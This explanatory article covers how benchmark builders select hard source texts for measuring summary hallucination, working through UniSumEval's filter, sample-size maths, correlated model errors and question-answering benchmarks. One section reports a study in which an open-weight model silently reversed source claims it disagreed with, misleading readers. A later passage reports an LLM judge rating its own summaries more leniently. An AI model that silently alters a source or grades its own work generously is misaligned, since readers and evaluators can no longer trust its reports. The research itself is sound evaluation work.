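# Selecting hard source texts for summary hallucination benchmarks

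## Why benchmark builders do not use a random set of texts

A summary hallucination benchmark measures how often language models misstate the documents they summarise or add unsupported claims. The builders collect a set of documents, called source texts, and each model under test, called a summariser, summarises every one. A human annotator, or another language model acting as judge, then compares each sentence of each summary with the source text. A model's hallucination rate is the share of its summaries in which the annotator or judge finds at least one statement that the source contradicts or does not support.

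Summarising suits the purpose because a summary can be checked against the source article alone, while checking a chatbot's account of a medieval king may require many sources. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025), by researchers at the software company Vectara, gives the more practical reason that the field already has plenty of labelled summaries and established automatic methods for evaluating them. The researchers are more broadly interested in retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system fetches documents and a model answers from them. That task also requires the model to stick to the text it is given.

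A random sample of the texts people want summarised would estimate the hallucination rate in ordinary use, but good models make too few mistakes on such texts to give a useful count. Mainly for this reason, some benchmark builders select harder texts. UniSumEval (2024) keeps a text only if at least one of a chosen pool of summarisers has already hallucinated on it, and FaithBench (2024) looks for texts on which automatic checkers disagree.

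### What counts as a hallucination

*Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022) gives the usual definition of hallucination as generated content that is "nonsensical or unfaithful to the provided source content". This includes statements that contradict the source, such as a summary that dates the approval of the first Ebola vaccine to 2021 when the article gives 2019. It also includes statements that the source doesn't support. If a summary of an article on COVID-19 vaccines reports that China has started clinical trials, but the article never mentions China, readers can neither confirm nor refute the claim from the article, so it is a hallucination even if it is true.

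A summary benchmark measures faithfulness, which is agreement with the source, rather than factuality, which is agreement with the world. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a document states that the most recent Summer Olympics took place in Cape Town. A user asks where, according to the document, the 2024 Games were held, and the model answers Paris. That answer is factually correct but unfaithful to the document.

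This distinction matters because current models do correct their sources. In *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026) wrote 940 pairs of short documents in the style of an institutional report. The documents in a pair share a template, but the central claim fits what models have learned in one and conflicts with it in the other. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reported the claim faithfully for 99.0% of the documents that fit and 66.7% of those that conflicted. Part of that shortfall was open refusal, which does not mislead the reader. Tülu 3 70B, an open-weight model, misled readers more often. After one stage of its training, it reversed the source's claim without telling the reader in 46.9% of its summaries on the safety-related part of the set. Zahraei and colleagues reserve the word "hallucination" for invented content and treat these reversals as a separate failure. Ji and colleagues'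 definition does count them as hallucinations, because a reversed claim contradicts its source.

The check also needs a threshold. *Averaging Bias* (2026), a study of human faithfulness labels, uses a strict one, under which a sentence passes only if the source directly supports or trivially entails every factual claim in it, and a doubtful sentence fails. A looser threshold can change the hallucination rate considerably. *Beyond Literal Summarization* (Vachhani, Shrisvastava and colleagues, 2026) generated clinical notes from 100 conversations between doctors and patients and checked the notes in three ways. The mean hallucination rate was 35.2% with a judge that accepted only explicit statements, 9.1% with a judge that also accepted reasonable medical inferences and could consult a medical knowledge base, and 10.4% with human annotators. A hallucination rate means little in any field without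 its definition, though the gap is probably unusually wide here because clinical notes call for more inference than news summaries do.

Checking strictly against the source can also penalize ordinary summaries for including correct information. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) compared human-written summaries with those of five recent models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. On one dataset, of science news, the human summaries scored below the models' average when only the source counted as evidence, but their scores recovered when the checkers could consult outside knowledge. Liu and colleagues attribute this to human writers deliberately adding correct background. Benchmark builders mostly accept this drawback because they want to know what a model does with the text it has.

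### Too few errors to count

The shortage of errors was already apparent when Friel and Sanyal (2023), in *ChainPoll*, searched existing datasets for material to test their hallucination detector. One candidate was SummEval, a widely used collection of news articles with summaries by older models. Using GPT-4 as judge, they found hallucinations in 20% of SummEval's summaries, but in only 3% of the summaries they had ChatGPT write for the same documents. Reddit posts, scientific papers and interview transcripts gave similarly low rates. Friel and Sanyal concluded that summarising had become "too easy" to make a good test, and they built their suite out of question answering and chat prompts instead.

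If 3% of summaries contain hallucinations, benchmark builders must pay annotators to read about 3,300 summaries to collect 100 hallucinated ones, and some 3,200 of those they read will contain no hallucinations. At a rate of 30%, annotators would read about 333. A small random set may also contain too few hallucinated summaries to collect any. With 100 texts and a true rate of 3%, the expected number is three, and there is about a one in twenty chance of finding none.

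Comparing two models is harder still. Suppose one model hallucinates in 2% of its summaries and another in 3%. The weaker model makes half as many errors again, which is a difference worth knowing about. If each model gets its own random sample of texts, the number of summaries needed per model is roughly

n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two hallucination rates. The 1.96 stands for a 5% risk of announcing a difference that does not exist, and the 0.84 for an 80% chance of detecting one that does. For 2% and 3% the formula gives about 3,800 summaries per model. With 1,000 per model, which sounds like a respectable benchmark, the chance of detecting the difference is only about 30%.

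If the builder selects harder texts and both rates rise fivefold, to 10% and 15%, the weaker model still makes 50% more errors, but the gap grows from one percentage point to five. The denominator is then 25 times larger, while the bracket in the numerator is only about four and a half times larger, so about 680 summaries per model are enough. With 1,000, the chance of detecting the difference is above 90%.

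This calculation slightly overstates the advantage of selection. All the models summarise the same texts, and such a paired comparison usually needs fewer summaries than one using independent samples, so a random set would probably need fewer than 3,800. Selection also takes extra work, because somebody has to produce and check summaries of the discarded texts before anyone knows that they are easy. It saves work overall when a cheap automatic judge does this first pass and people label only summaries of the remaining texts. The saving repeats with each new model, because its summaries need labelling but the builder can reuse the selected texts.

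The fivefold rise is the shakier assumption, because hard texts may not raise every model's hallucination rate by the same factor. If they raise one model's rate sixfold and another's threefold, the smaller sample gives a precise comparison of the two models on hard texts that does not hold for a random set of texts.

The 2023 figures may no longer apply if models have improved or texts have become more demanding, but the newer figures are hard to compare, partly because researchers count different things. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* describes a study in which Asgari and colleagues (2025) had clinicians check 12,999 sentences of model-written clinical notes. They found hallucinations in 1.47% of the sentences and rated 44% of those hallucinations as significant, meaning that they could affect a patient's diagnosis or treatment. Counted per note, the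 rate would be about 26% if each note had 20 sentences and hallucinations occurred independently, and lower if they clustered in a few notes. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist for studies of medical summaries, cites hallucination rates from 1.47% to 61.6%.

Of these results, the best guide to the failure rate on short, unsurprising documents is probably Claude Sonnet 4.6's 1.0% on the agreeable documents of Zahraei and colleagues. The true rate is likely higher, since their judge looked only at how the summary handled the central claim. But at 1%, a builder needs 10,000 summaries to find 100 bad ones. Bad summaries are still scarce for easy texts, and a random sample of everyday material contains many easy texts.

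Builders of other hallucination tests have had the same problem. *HalluHard* (2026), a benchmark of long conversations in law, medicine, research and coding, notes that many existing benchmarks "saturate quickly as models improve", meaning that scores bunch up near the best possible value and no longer separate the models. The leading models on Vectara's public leaderboard, which ranks models by how often they hallucinate in summaries, had clustered in this way before Vectara switched to longer and more difficult articles in 2025. A builder can also abandon summarising, as Friel and Sanyal did, or keep the task and discard the easy texts.

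### Ranking models, testing detectors, estimating what users meet

Whether a hard set is the right set depends on what its builder wants to find out.

A benchmark that ranks summarisers needs texts on which the models' scores differ. Bang and colleagues ask that scores vary more between models than between repeated runs of the same model. A builder can drop any text that every model summarises without error, because it doesn't help to rank them. However, the models may rank differently on everyday texts, so the ranking may hold only for hard ones. Such a ranking might suit someone choosing a model to summarise legal contracts, but it might not suit someone choosing one to summarise email.

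Testing a detector, which is a program that flags hallucinations, requires a different mixture, with many hallucinated summaries and many faithful ones, preferably faithful ones that look suspicious. The proportion of hallucinated summaries affects how many of the detector's flags are right. For example, if a detector catches 80% of hallucinated summaries and wrongly flags 10% of faithful ones, it raises 310 flags among 1,000 summaries with a hallucination rate of 30%, and 240 of them are right. Among 1,000 summaries with a rate of 3%, the same detector raises 121 flags, and only 24 are right.

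One detector tested in *SHAM-Bench* (Huang and Lane, 2026) scored far better on data where hallucinations were common than on data where they were rare. Huang and Lane pooled human-labelled data from six earlier datasets and scored detectors by F1, which combines the share of flags that are right with the share of hallucinations caught. In one collection of older model summaries, 91% of the responses contain a hallucination. If scoring went response by response, a program that flagged every response would get an F1 of 0.95 there, but only 0.06 at a hallucination rate of 3%. The detector PsiloQA behaved much like that program, flagging nearly all examples. Scored on the exact words it marked, it reached an F1 of 0.547 on the older summaries and 0.072 on a question-answering set in which annotators had marked only about 4% of the words. Someone who had tested it only on the older summaries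 would have thought it one of the better detectors.

Estimating how often users will meet an error requires ordinary texts in ordinary proportions, and a lot of labelling because errors are rare. OpenAI published a chart of such estimates for GPT-5 in 2025, based on real ChatGPT traffic with web browsing switched on. In that chart, 4.8% of responses from GPT-5 in its thinking mode contained at least one major incorrect claim, compared with 20.6% for the older GPT-4o. These figures measure factuality, so they don't show how faithful the models' summaries are, but they come from the kind of sample such an estimate needs. A selected set cannot provide this estimate directly. A model that hallucinates on 15% of the selected texts might do so on 3% of everyday ones, or on 1%, depending on how severe the selection was.

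As a builder adds more difficult texts to the set, the builder needs fewer labels to tell models apart, but the scores become less representative of what users will experience. Friel and Sanyal wanted their datasets to be both challenging and realistic, and Bang and colleagues include real-world applicability and sensitivity among their criteria, but a single set of texts rarely achieves both in full. OpenAI acknowledges this trade-off for its tests of disallowed content in its 2026 system card for GPT-5.6. Its older tests had become relatively saturated, so it built new ones around cases that its existing models were not yet handling well, and it warns that the resulting error rates are "not representative of average production traffic".

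Results from Zahraei and colleagues show how much the choice of texts can change the failure rate a benchmark reports. Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed on 1.0% of the agreeable versions of their documents and 33.3% of the conflicting ones, so a benchmark with equal numbers of each would report a failure rate of about 17%. To estimate the failure rate in everyday use from any of these figures, a reader needs to know how the builder chose the texts and how common each kind is in the material people want summarised.

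## Running the selection, step by step

Lee, Yun and colleagues (2024) describe the selection for *UniSumEval* in enough detail for others to repeat it. They wanted one benchmark that could both rank summarisers and test automatic evaluators of summaries. To make the benchmark harder, they filtered the texts they had collected before paying people to read the summaries.

### From 1,800 texts to 225

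The selection began with nine existing datasets, each from a different domain. Five contain prose: WikiHow (lifestyle advice), CNN/DM (news), GovReport (government reports), PubMed (medical literature) and SQuALITY (science fiction). The other four contain dialogue: MultiWOZ (bookings), DialogSum (daily life), MediaSum (interviews) and MeetingBank (meetings). The WikiHow texts in the final benchmark average 66 words, and the GovReport texts about 6,300.

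They drew 200 texts at random from the test portion of each dataset, for a total of 1,800 candidates. Nine models then summarised every candidate. Two were small models that other developers had trained specifically to summarise (BART-Large and Flan-T5-Large), four were general-purpose models with downloadable weights (Phi-2, Mistral 7B, Llama 2 13B and Mixtral 8x7B), and three were proprietary (GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4-turbo and Claude 2.1). Using only the test portions was sensible because the versions of BART and Flan-T5 that summarised the prose texts had been trained on CNN/DM's training portion.

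Lee and colleagues generated nine summaries of each of the 1,800 texts, 16,200 in all, at temperature 1. Temperature controls how random a model's choice of each word is. At 0 the model always picks the most likely next word, while at 1 it draws words in proportion to the probabilities it assigns them. The same model can therefore summarise a text faithfully on one run and wrongly on the next. With only one summary per model and text, a benchmark builder can't tell a text that a model reliably gets wrong from one it got wrong once by chance, and both kinds pass the filter.

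Claude 2.1, one of the nine summarisers, also acted as judge. For each summary, it received the source text and a numbered list of the summary's sentences. It was instructed to compare each sentence with the source, explain any error in one sentence, and then name the type of error or answer "no error". If Claude 2.1 found an error in at least one of the nine summaries, Lee and colleagues called the text "hallucinogenic" and it qualified for the benchmark.

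Of the 1,800 sampled texts, 1,199 qualified. The paper doesn't give a selection rate, but this works out to about 67%, so the rule removed only a third of the texts.

That is a mild filter, because a text qualifies if the judge flags even one sentence across its nine summaries. Summaries in the final benchmark average about four sentences, so the judge checks roughly 36 sentences per text. If it flagged just 3% of sentences, independently of one another, 67% of texts would qualify. Real errors cluster in difficult texts, so the true flag rate must have been higher than 3%, but each text still had many chances to qualify.

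Lee and colleagues then drew 25 qualifying texts from each dataset, for a total of 225 texts and, with nine summaries each, 2,025 summaries. Of UniSumEval's 1,800 initial texts, the selection rule discarded 601. The final draw, which did not depend on difficulty, left out another 974, so the one-in-eight share that remained makes the rule look stricter than it was. Since 1,199 texts qualified for 225 places, the rule could have been much stricter.

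The quota of 25 per dataset keeps the most error-prone kinds of text from crowding out the rest. But the paper reports only the total number of texts that qualified, so readers can't tell how selective the filter was for each dataset. Suppose that 190 of the 200 meetings qualified but only 60 of the 200 WikiHow texts. The 25 meetings would then have passed a much weaker filter than the 25 WikiHow texts. A builder who repeats the procedure should publish the count for each dataset.

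### What the judge counted as an error

The judge could choose from four types of error. Lee and colleagues illustrate them with a short passage about the Jefferson Library, which dates from 1910, stands in a city park and houses a large collection of rare books.

| Type | What goes wrong | Example from the library passage |
|---|---|---|
| Out-of-article error | The sentence adds a fact or opinion that the source can't confirm | The library was the first to lend books online |
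| Entity error | The sentence gets a name, number, pronoun or main subject wrong | The "Jefferson School" houses the rare books |
| Relation error | A wrong verb, preposition or adjective changes how things are related | The library stands beside the park |
| Sentence error | The whole sentence contradicts the source | The library is a modern structure |

An out-of-article error is unsupported content, and the other three types are different ways of contradicting the source. Those three can be hard to tell apart. For example, calling a building from 1910 "modern" could count as a relation error because the adjective is wrong. The overlap doesn't affect the selection, since an error of any type qualifies a text. The types are more useful afterwards, for seeing what kinds of mistake a selected set contains. In UniSumEval, the proprietary models contradicted their sources less often than the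 other summarisers did, and they made almost no relation errors except in long dialogues.

A builder has to decide how strict the judge should be. UniSumEval used a strict judge, instructed to count a sentence as free of error only if it aligned "explicitly" with the source. A more lenient judge would have passed more of the 16,200 summaries, so fewer than 1,199 texts would have qualified. The selection rate therefore depends on the judge's instructions as well as on the texts and the models.

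### Labelling the selected summaries by hand

All checking up to this point was automated. Lee and colleagues then hired workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, to check the 8,133 sentences in the 2,025 summaries of the selected texts. Three workers labeled each sentence independently. To qualify, a worker needed at least 1,000 accepted tasks, an approval rating above 95% and a perfect score on a ten-question English test that imitated the real work.

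The workers got a good deal of help. For each summary sentence, the software highlighted the 30% of source sentences most similar to it, so that nobody had to search a 6,000-word government report unaided. It also displayed Claude 2.1's verdict on the sentence along with its one-line reason. These came free, because the people were checking the same summaries that Claude 2.1 had already judged during the selection. (It also means that the very error that got a text into the benchmark counts towards the scores, which matters for interpreting them.)

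People who are shown a machine judge's verdict may click "agree" without reading. To catch this, Lee and colleagues replaced 20% of the tasks with ones whose answers they already knew. The workers rejected about 19% of the judge's flags and found errors in 2.6% of the sentences it had passed.

The help made the workers agree with one another far more often. Lee and colleagues measured this with Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. In a trial of the different kinds of help, alpha was 0.28 with highlighting alone, 0.55 when workers also saw the verdict and 0.63 when they saw the reason too. Over the whole benchmark it averaged 0.60, ranging from 0.78 for WikiHow and DialogSum down to 0.42 for the medical papers. The rise from 0.28 to 0.63 doesn't by itself show that quality improved, because three people who all defer to the same machine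 will agree with one another whether or not it is right.

The human labelling cost more than $30,000, or about $15 per summary. For that sum, workers judged faithfulness, checked lists of the key facts in each text, and marked which summary sentences conveyed them. The key-fact labels were used to score completeness (the share of key facts that a summary includes) and conciseness (the share of its sentences that convey a key fact). At the same price per summary, labelling all 16,200 summaries by hand would have cost about $240,000.

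### Why the best models still scored 97%

UniSumEval's faithfulness score is the percentage of a summary's sentences that contain no factual error, averaged over summaries. On the selected texts, Claude 2.1 scored 97.4%, GPT-4-turbo 96.8%, Mixtral 96.6% and GPT-3.5-turbo 96.2%, while BART scored 84.1%, Phi-2 81.2% and Flan-T5 80.4%. Newer models have long superseded all nine tested, so the scores are no longer useful for choosing a summariser. But they do show that the best models got nearly every sentence right even on texts chosen because they cause hallucinations.

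A text was selected if even one of nine models failed on it, and the weaker models produced most of the failures. The three proprietary models wrote about a third of the sentences in the benchmark but accounted for only 12% of the judge's flags. Many of the texts were therefore hard for BART or Phi-2 but easy for GPT-4-turbo. Claude 2.1 scored 100% on both the government reports and the medical papers, meaning the annotators found no errors in its summaries of 50 texts selected as likely to cause hallucinations. GPT-4-turbo scored 100% on the booking conversations.

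Another reason is that the filter is mild. If two thirds of all texts qualify, the average qualifying text can't be very different from the average text overall.

The score measures the share of sentences that are faithful, so a four-sentence summary with one false sentence still gets 75%, though a reader might reasonably judge it more harshly. Claude 2.1's 97.4% means that about one sentence in 40 was wrong. If each summary had four sentences and errors were independent, about 10% of its summaries would contain at least one hallucination. The same calculation gives about 43% for BART, though its summaries were probably a little shorter. Both figures would be lower if errors cluster in a few summaries. A faithfulness score of 97% and a hallucination rate of 10% may therefore describe the same performance, although the second sounds much worse.

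The selected texts separated strong summarisers from weak ones, but not the strong ones from each other. Separating models of similar strength was a large part of the reason for selecting hard texts. Claude 2.1 led GPT-4-turbo by 0.6 points, but each model wrote only about 900 sentences. With samples of that size, the standard error of the difference is about 0.8 points, so the order of the top two could easily be luck.

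Models can also score high on faithfulness by including few facts in their summaries. Phi-2, one of the weakest models overall, scored 100% on the government reports, where its summaries included under 20% of the key facts. Claude 2.1 beat GPT-4-turbo on faithfulness but covered only 50% of the key facts, compared with 66% for GPT-4-turbo. A benchmark that reports only faithfulness would reward leaving out key facts, so the extra labelling was probably worthwhile.

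Lee and colleagues also tried making texts harder by editing them. In the 25 booking conversations, they replaced places, times, phone numbers and similar details with placeholders, about eight per conversation. They tested the two best summarisers from each group, and all six became less faithful, by between 1.0 and 3.8 points, because they tended to fill the blanks with details that were wrong or absent from the text. GPT-4-turbo fell from 100% to 98%. A change of a point or two on 25 texts could be chance for any one model, but all six fell. A builder whose selected texts turn out to be too easy could edit them this way, at least where users summarise redacted documents, as call centres and legal services do.

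### What later benchmarks did with the step

Most of the same researchers built a successor to UniSumEval, MSumBench, and dropped the selection step. In *Towards Multi-dimensional Evaluation of LLM Summarization across Domains and Languages*, Min, Lee and colleagues (2025) sampled 25 documents from each of six of the original nine datasets and describe no filter for errors. They translated the 150 documents into Chinese to test summaries in both languages. They don't say why they left the filter out. One possible reason is that it removed too few texts to justify the work. For UniSumEval, the researchers had to generate and judge eight times as many summaries as they kept to remove a third of the texts.

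Scores were lower on texts that nobody had chosen for difficulty. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored highest in English at 89.4%, followed by Qwen 2.5 72B at 88.0%, while GPT-4o scored 86.1%. All three were newer and generally more capable than the models in UniSumEval, yet they scored well below Claude 2.1's 97.4% on that benchmark.

The comparison is more direct for BART, because both benchmarks tested the same versions of it. On the six datasets they share, BART averaged 85.5% on UniSumEval's selected texts and 77.6% on MSumBench's unselected ones. If selection were the main influence on the scores, BART should have scored lower on the selected texts. Some of the difference may be luck, since each dataset contributes only 25 texts, and BART's score on the meetings alone fell from 74.7% to 50.3%. But the labelling had also changed, and that probably explains some of the difference too.

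Min and colleagues distrusted UniSumEval's human labels, so they asked two postgraduate specialists in language processing to relabel 624 sentences from it and 624 from MSumBench. The specialists discussed each case until they agreed, and Min and colleagues treated the resulting labels as the truth. They then computed the balanced accuracy of the original labels, which averages the accuracy on faithful sentences with the accuracy on erroneous ones so that the more numerous faithful sentences don't dominate the score. It was 80.1% for UniSumEval and 92.8% for MSumBench. In UniSumEval, 95% of the wrong labels matched the judge's verdict, which the workers had been shown. Min and colleagues conclude that the workers had blindly accepted the judge's verdicts and that this inflated their agreement with one another.

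They have a new method to promote, and some of those matches would have occurred anyway, because a sentence that misleads a judge can mislead a person too. Even so, they were frank about their own earlier benchmark, and the finding suggests that the 20% of tasks with known answers had not solved the problem. The paper doesn't establish that most of the wrong labels were errors the workers let through, but this seems likely, and if so, UniSumEval's scores of 97% are partly a result of lenient labelling. Claude 2.1's first place is especially suspect, because the workers saw Claude 2.1's verdicts on its own summaries. Min and colleagues found that its successor, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, rated its own summaries more generously than other models did, although Llama 3.1 70B rated its own more harshly.

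MSumBench replaced the single verdict with a staged debate between three copies of Llama 3.1 70B. One copy argues that the sentence is faithful, a second argues that it isn't, and a third reviews both arguments and proposes a label. The workers see the arguments, the proposed label and references to the relevant source sentences before deciding. This step is independent of selecting hard texts, so a builder can combine the two.

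Other summarisation work seems mainly to reuse texts that have already been selected. In *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness*, Ding, Luo and colleagues (2025) took their documents from FaithBench's selected texts. They removed self-contradictory documents and any that were less than twice as long as their summaries, then added new summaries by GPT-5, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen3-8B. They ran no new selection against these newer models, but about 6% of GPT-5's sentences still contained hallucinations. *Decoupling Generation and Selection for Budget-Constrained Faithful Summarization* (2026) also uses FaithBench's passages, to test a method for keeping summaries closer to their sources. Reuse spares researchers from running a pool of models, but the texts are still those that were difficult for the tools of 2024.

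Filtering by model error has been more common in question answering than in summarization. For example, *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) uses it to pick hard questions.

### The procedure

The steps below are UniSumEval's, plus two added because of the problems above: counting the qualifying texts in each dataset, and having people label a sample of sentences without seeing the judge's verdict.

1. Choose datasets that cover the kinds of text the benchmark is meant to represent. Draw a random sample from the test portion of each, several times larger than the number of texts to be kept.
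2. Have every model in the pool summarise every sampled text. Record the model versions, the prompt and the temperature.
3. Have a judge label each sentence of each summary and give a reason for each label.
4. Keep the texts that meet the selection rule, for example those on which at least one model erred. Record how many qualify in each dataset.
5. Draw the same number of qualifying texts at random from each dataset.
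6. Have at least three people label every sentence of the summaries of those texts, with the relevant source passages highlighted. Hide the judge's verdict for some of the sentences, and compare those labels with the rest.
7. Compute the scores from the human labels, and publish them together with the selection rule, the list of models in the pool and the selection rate.

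## Choosing the models and how many of them must err

The benchmark builder chooses which summarisers go in the pool and the number of them, k, that must hallucinate on a text for it to be kept. UniSumEval used nine models and k = 1, the loosest rule for a given pool. The strictest rule, "all err", keeps only texts on which every model hallucinates. Raising k by one can shrink the selected set to a fraction of its size, and so can changing the models while keeping k the same.

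### How many texts each rule keeps

Suppose the pool has m models, and model i hallucinates on a share pᵢ of all the candidate texts. This share is its base rate. Suppose also that the errors are independent, so that one model's failure on a text says nothing about whether the next model will fail on it. The chance that every model gets through a text cleanly is then the product of the (1 − pᵢ), and the rest of the texts pass:

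P(at least one errs) = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₘ)

If nine models each err independently on 10% of texts, at least one model errs on 1 − 0.9⁹, or about 61%, of the texts. Requiring at least two models to err also removes the texts on which exactly one did. These are 9 × 0.1 × 0.9⁸, or 39%, of all texts, so 23% remain. Requiring at least three removes another 17% and leaves 5%. Requiring all nine leaves one text in a billion.

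UniSumEval started with 1,800 candidate texts. These rules would keep about 1,100 of them at k = 1, 405 at k = 2 and 95 at k = 3. A builder who wants 225 texts could therefore use k = 2 but not k = 3.

The share of texts that pass the filter depends heavily on how often each model errs. Five models that each err on 3% of texts would pass only 14% of them if at least one model must err (k = 1), and under 1% if at least two must (k = 2). Without knowing the model pool, a reader therefore can't tell whether "at least one model errs" is a mild filter or a severe one.

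### Models tend to fail on the same texts

Different models' errors are unlikely to be independent. Some texts are harder for every model because they are long, ambiguous or full of similar names, and models trained on much the same data probably make some of the same mistakes.

A simple way to put shared errors into the calculation comes from Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, who study how to combine the answers of several models. For each item, model j gets a hidden score

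Zⱼ = √ρ · U + √(1 − ρ) · ξⱼ

and errs if that score falls below a threshold, which is set so that the model errs at its own base rate. U is how easy the item is, and all the models share it. ξⱼ is luck that belongs to model j alone. Both follow a standard normal distribution. The correlation ρ determines how much the shared part matters. At 0 the errors are independent, and at 1 models with equal base rates fail on exactly the same items.

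The table applies this to nine summarisers with a base rate of 10% each.

| Rule | Independent errors | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one errs | 61% | 39% | 25% |
| At least two err | 23% | 21% | 17% |
| At least three err | 5% | 13% | 13% |
| All nine err | one in a billion | 0.2% | 1.8% |

In every column the nine models make 0.9 errors per text on average, but sharing concentrates those errors in fewer texts, so fewer texts have at least one error and more have three or nine. The formula that assumes independence therefore overstates how many texts a loose rule keeps and understates how many a strict rule keeps. The figure for k = 2 barely changes, at least with these base rates, so it is the easiest of these to plan around.

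The best measurements for judging which column is realistic come from question answering. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 67 models on MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems. The average correlation (ρ above) was 0.78. Of the 330 problems that had a result for every model, all 67 models failed on 17, or 5.2%. The one-factor formula predicts only 2.1% at that correlation, so it understated how often all the models fail together, even though it allows for shared errors. Because 17 is a small count, the true rate could be anywhere from 3% to 8%. But Chen also proves that correlations between pairs of models cannot determine the all-fail rate, however precise the measurements are, so a benchmark builder has to run the models to find out how many texts an "all err" rule will keep.

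Errors in summaries are probably less correlated than errors in mathematics. A model given a mathematics problem has to attempt its one answer, but a summariser can leave out the confusing paragraph, and at a temperature of 1 it may do so on one run and not on the next. The middle column may therefore be a better guess than the right-hand one.

### Weak models decide most of what gets in

The formula for k = 1 also implies that strong models have almost no effect on which texts enter the benchmark when the pool includes weaker ones, although the strong models are usually the ones people want to compare. This matters more for the benchmark's quality than the size of the set does. Suppose a pool has two weak models that each err on 40% of texts, four middling ones that each err on 15% and three strong ones that each err on 5%. If errors are independent, 84% of texts pass. Removing the three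 strong models lowers this to 81%, while removing only the two weak ones lowers it to 55%.

UniSumEval's pool was uneven in this way, and most of the judge's flags were for its weaker models. Lee and colleagues' breakdown counts each flag three times, once per annotator.

| Group | Models | Flags (counted three times) | Share of all flags | Share of the group's sentences flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
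| Small non-LLM summarisers | 2 | 942 | 46% | 21% |
| Open-weight models | 4 | 870 | 42% | 7% |
| Proprietary models | 3 | 249 | 12% | 3% |

BART and Flan-T5, the two small models, wrote 18% of the sentences and drew nearly half of the flags.

These figures also imply that the proprietary models made errors on at most 83 of the 225 texts. The 249 flags, divided by three, come to 83 sentences, which could each come from a different text. At least 142 texts, or 63% of the benchmark, were therefore included only because a weaker model made an error. Lee and colleagues wanted texts that could cause hallucinations "even with the latest models", but their rule didn't require the latest models to hallucinate on any of them.

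They could have used only the three proprietary models, which would have required a third as many summaries in the selection stage. At least one strong model would then have failed, according to the judge, on every text kept. If the 225 texts are typical of the 1,199 that qualified, this approach would have kept at most about 440 of the 1,800 candidates. That might still have been enough to fill 225 places, although perhaps not 25 in every dataset.

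Raising k doesn't fully solve this. At k = 2, errors from BART and Flan-T5 alone are enough to admit a text. At k = 3, only one more model has to err, and Phi-2 was about as unreliable as those two. If a builder has a reason to keep weak models in the pool, a better rule is to require at least one error from the strong group, regardless of how many others err.

One reason to include weak models is that a benchmark for detectors needs many hallucinated summaries, and weak models readily produce them. But choosing the texts and choosing the summaries are separate decisions, so a builder can select the texts with strong models and then have weak models summarise them as well.

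### What recent question-answering benchmarks chose

People who build question-answering benchmarks face the same decision and have made it in quite different ways. Their task is easier in one way, because they can mark a short answer right or wrong instead of checking a summary sentence by sentence.

*SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) cleaned up SimpleQA, OpenAI's set of short factual questions that models answer from memory. Near the end of the process, it cut the set from 1,073 questions to 1,000 by discarding those that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet all answered correctly. At least one model failed each remaining question, so this is k = 1 again, with a small pool of strong models.

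The filter was meant to restore some of the difficulty that the benchmark lost when its builders removed ambiguous and mislabelled questions. It removed only 7% of the questions, which isn't surprising because SimpleQA was already hard. If three models each fail on 60% of questions, independently, the rule keeps 94%. The final size is a round number, which suggests that the builders fixed it in advance, so all three models may have answered more than the 73 discarded questions correctly. The score of Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger model outside the pool, fell from 58.4 to 55.6, almost exactly the drop to expect if it had answered all 73 correctly.

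Haas and colleagues also used the pool's errors earlier, when several questions relied on the same web page. They kept one at random from those that all three models had got wrong, or any question from the group if there were none. They applied the same preference when removing near-duplicates and when balancing topics and answer types, which cut the set from 1,855 questions to 1,218. Preferring hard items is a useful alternative to a fixed k because an easier item fills the place when no hard one exists, so the builder never runs short. For summaries, a builder could rank the candidates within each dataset by how many models erred on them and take the top 25.

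*The FACTS Leaderboard* went to the other extreme in FACTS Parametric, its test of what models know without looking anything up. It started with questions that reflected the interests of many users and favoured the less popular topics among them. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered each question provisionally using a search tool, and only questions whose answer was supported by a Wikipedia page in the search results were kept. Five strong open-weight models then tried the same questions without search. Under this "all err" rule, a question survived only if none of the five matched the provisional answer. Three human annotators verified each surviving question and its answer, and corrected or rejected the bad ones.

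The builders selected questions using open-weight models to keep the selection separate from the proprietary models scored on the leaderboard. An "all err" rule makes this separation almost compulsory, since every model in the pool has by definition failed every question that survives. The questions remained answerable, with the proprietary models scoring from 15.7% (Grok 4 Fast) to 76.4% (Gemini 3 Pro). This spread is much wider than the one among the best summarisers in UniSumEval.

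The separation isn't complete, however, because the leaderboard also scores Gemini 2.5 Pro, which supplied the provisional answers. If a provisional answer was wrong, five models that gave the right one would all have counted as failures, and the question would have passed as hard. The annotators were meant to catch such cases. Without them, a strict rule would have let many of Gemini's mistakes into the benchmark.

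FACTS Search, another part of the same leaderboard, has no such separation. Its builders excluded every question that Gemini 2.5 Flash could answer without searching, and they also score Gemini 2.5 Flash. They had a different purpose, which was to find questions that require a search tool. One model's failure without the tool is some evidence of that, but only for that model, since another may answer correctly without searching.

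*HalluHard* shows that a benchmark can be hard without such a filter. The paper describes no step that drops questions that models answered well. Its builders chose material they expected models to struggle with. Half of the research questions come from papers with between 5 and 30 citations, which models are unlikely to have seen discussed much. The coding questions cover Scala, R and Elixir as well as Python. Outside the coding tasks, each model must cite sources for its factual claims. Another model reads the conversation and asks two follow-up questions, so that early mistakes can carry over into later turns.

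The result was hard enough that the best configuration, Claude Opus 4.5 with web search, had a hallucination rate of 30.2%, and GPT-5-nano's was 85.1%. The results by programming language suggest that obscurity raises error rates, though by very different amounts depending on the model. GPT-5 hallucinated in 62.0% of its answers about Elixir and 28.7% of those about Python. For Claude Opus 4.5 without web search, the figures were 23.3% and 20.0%.

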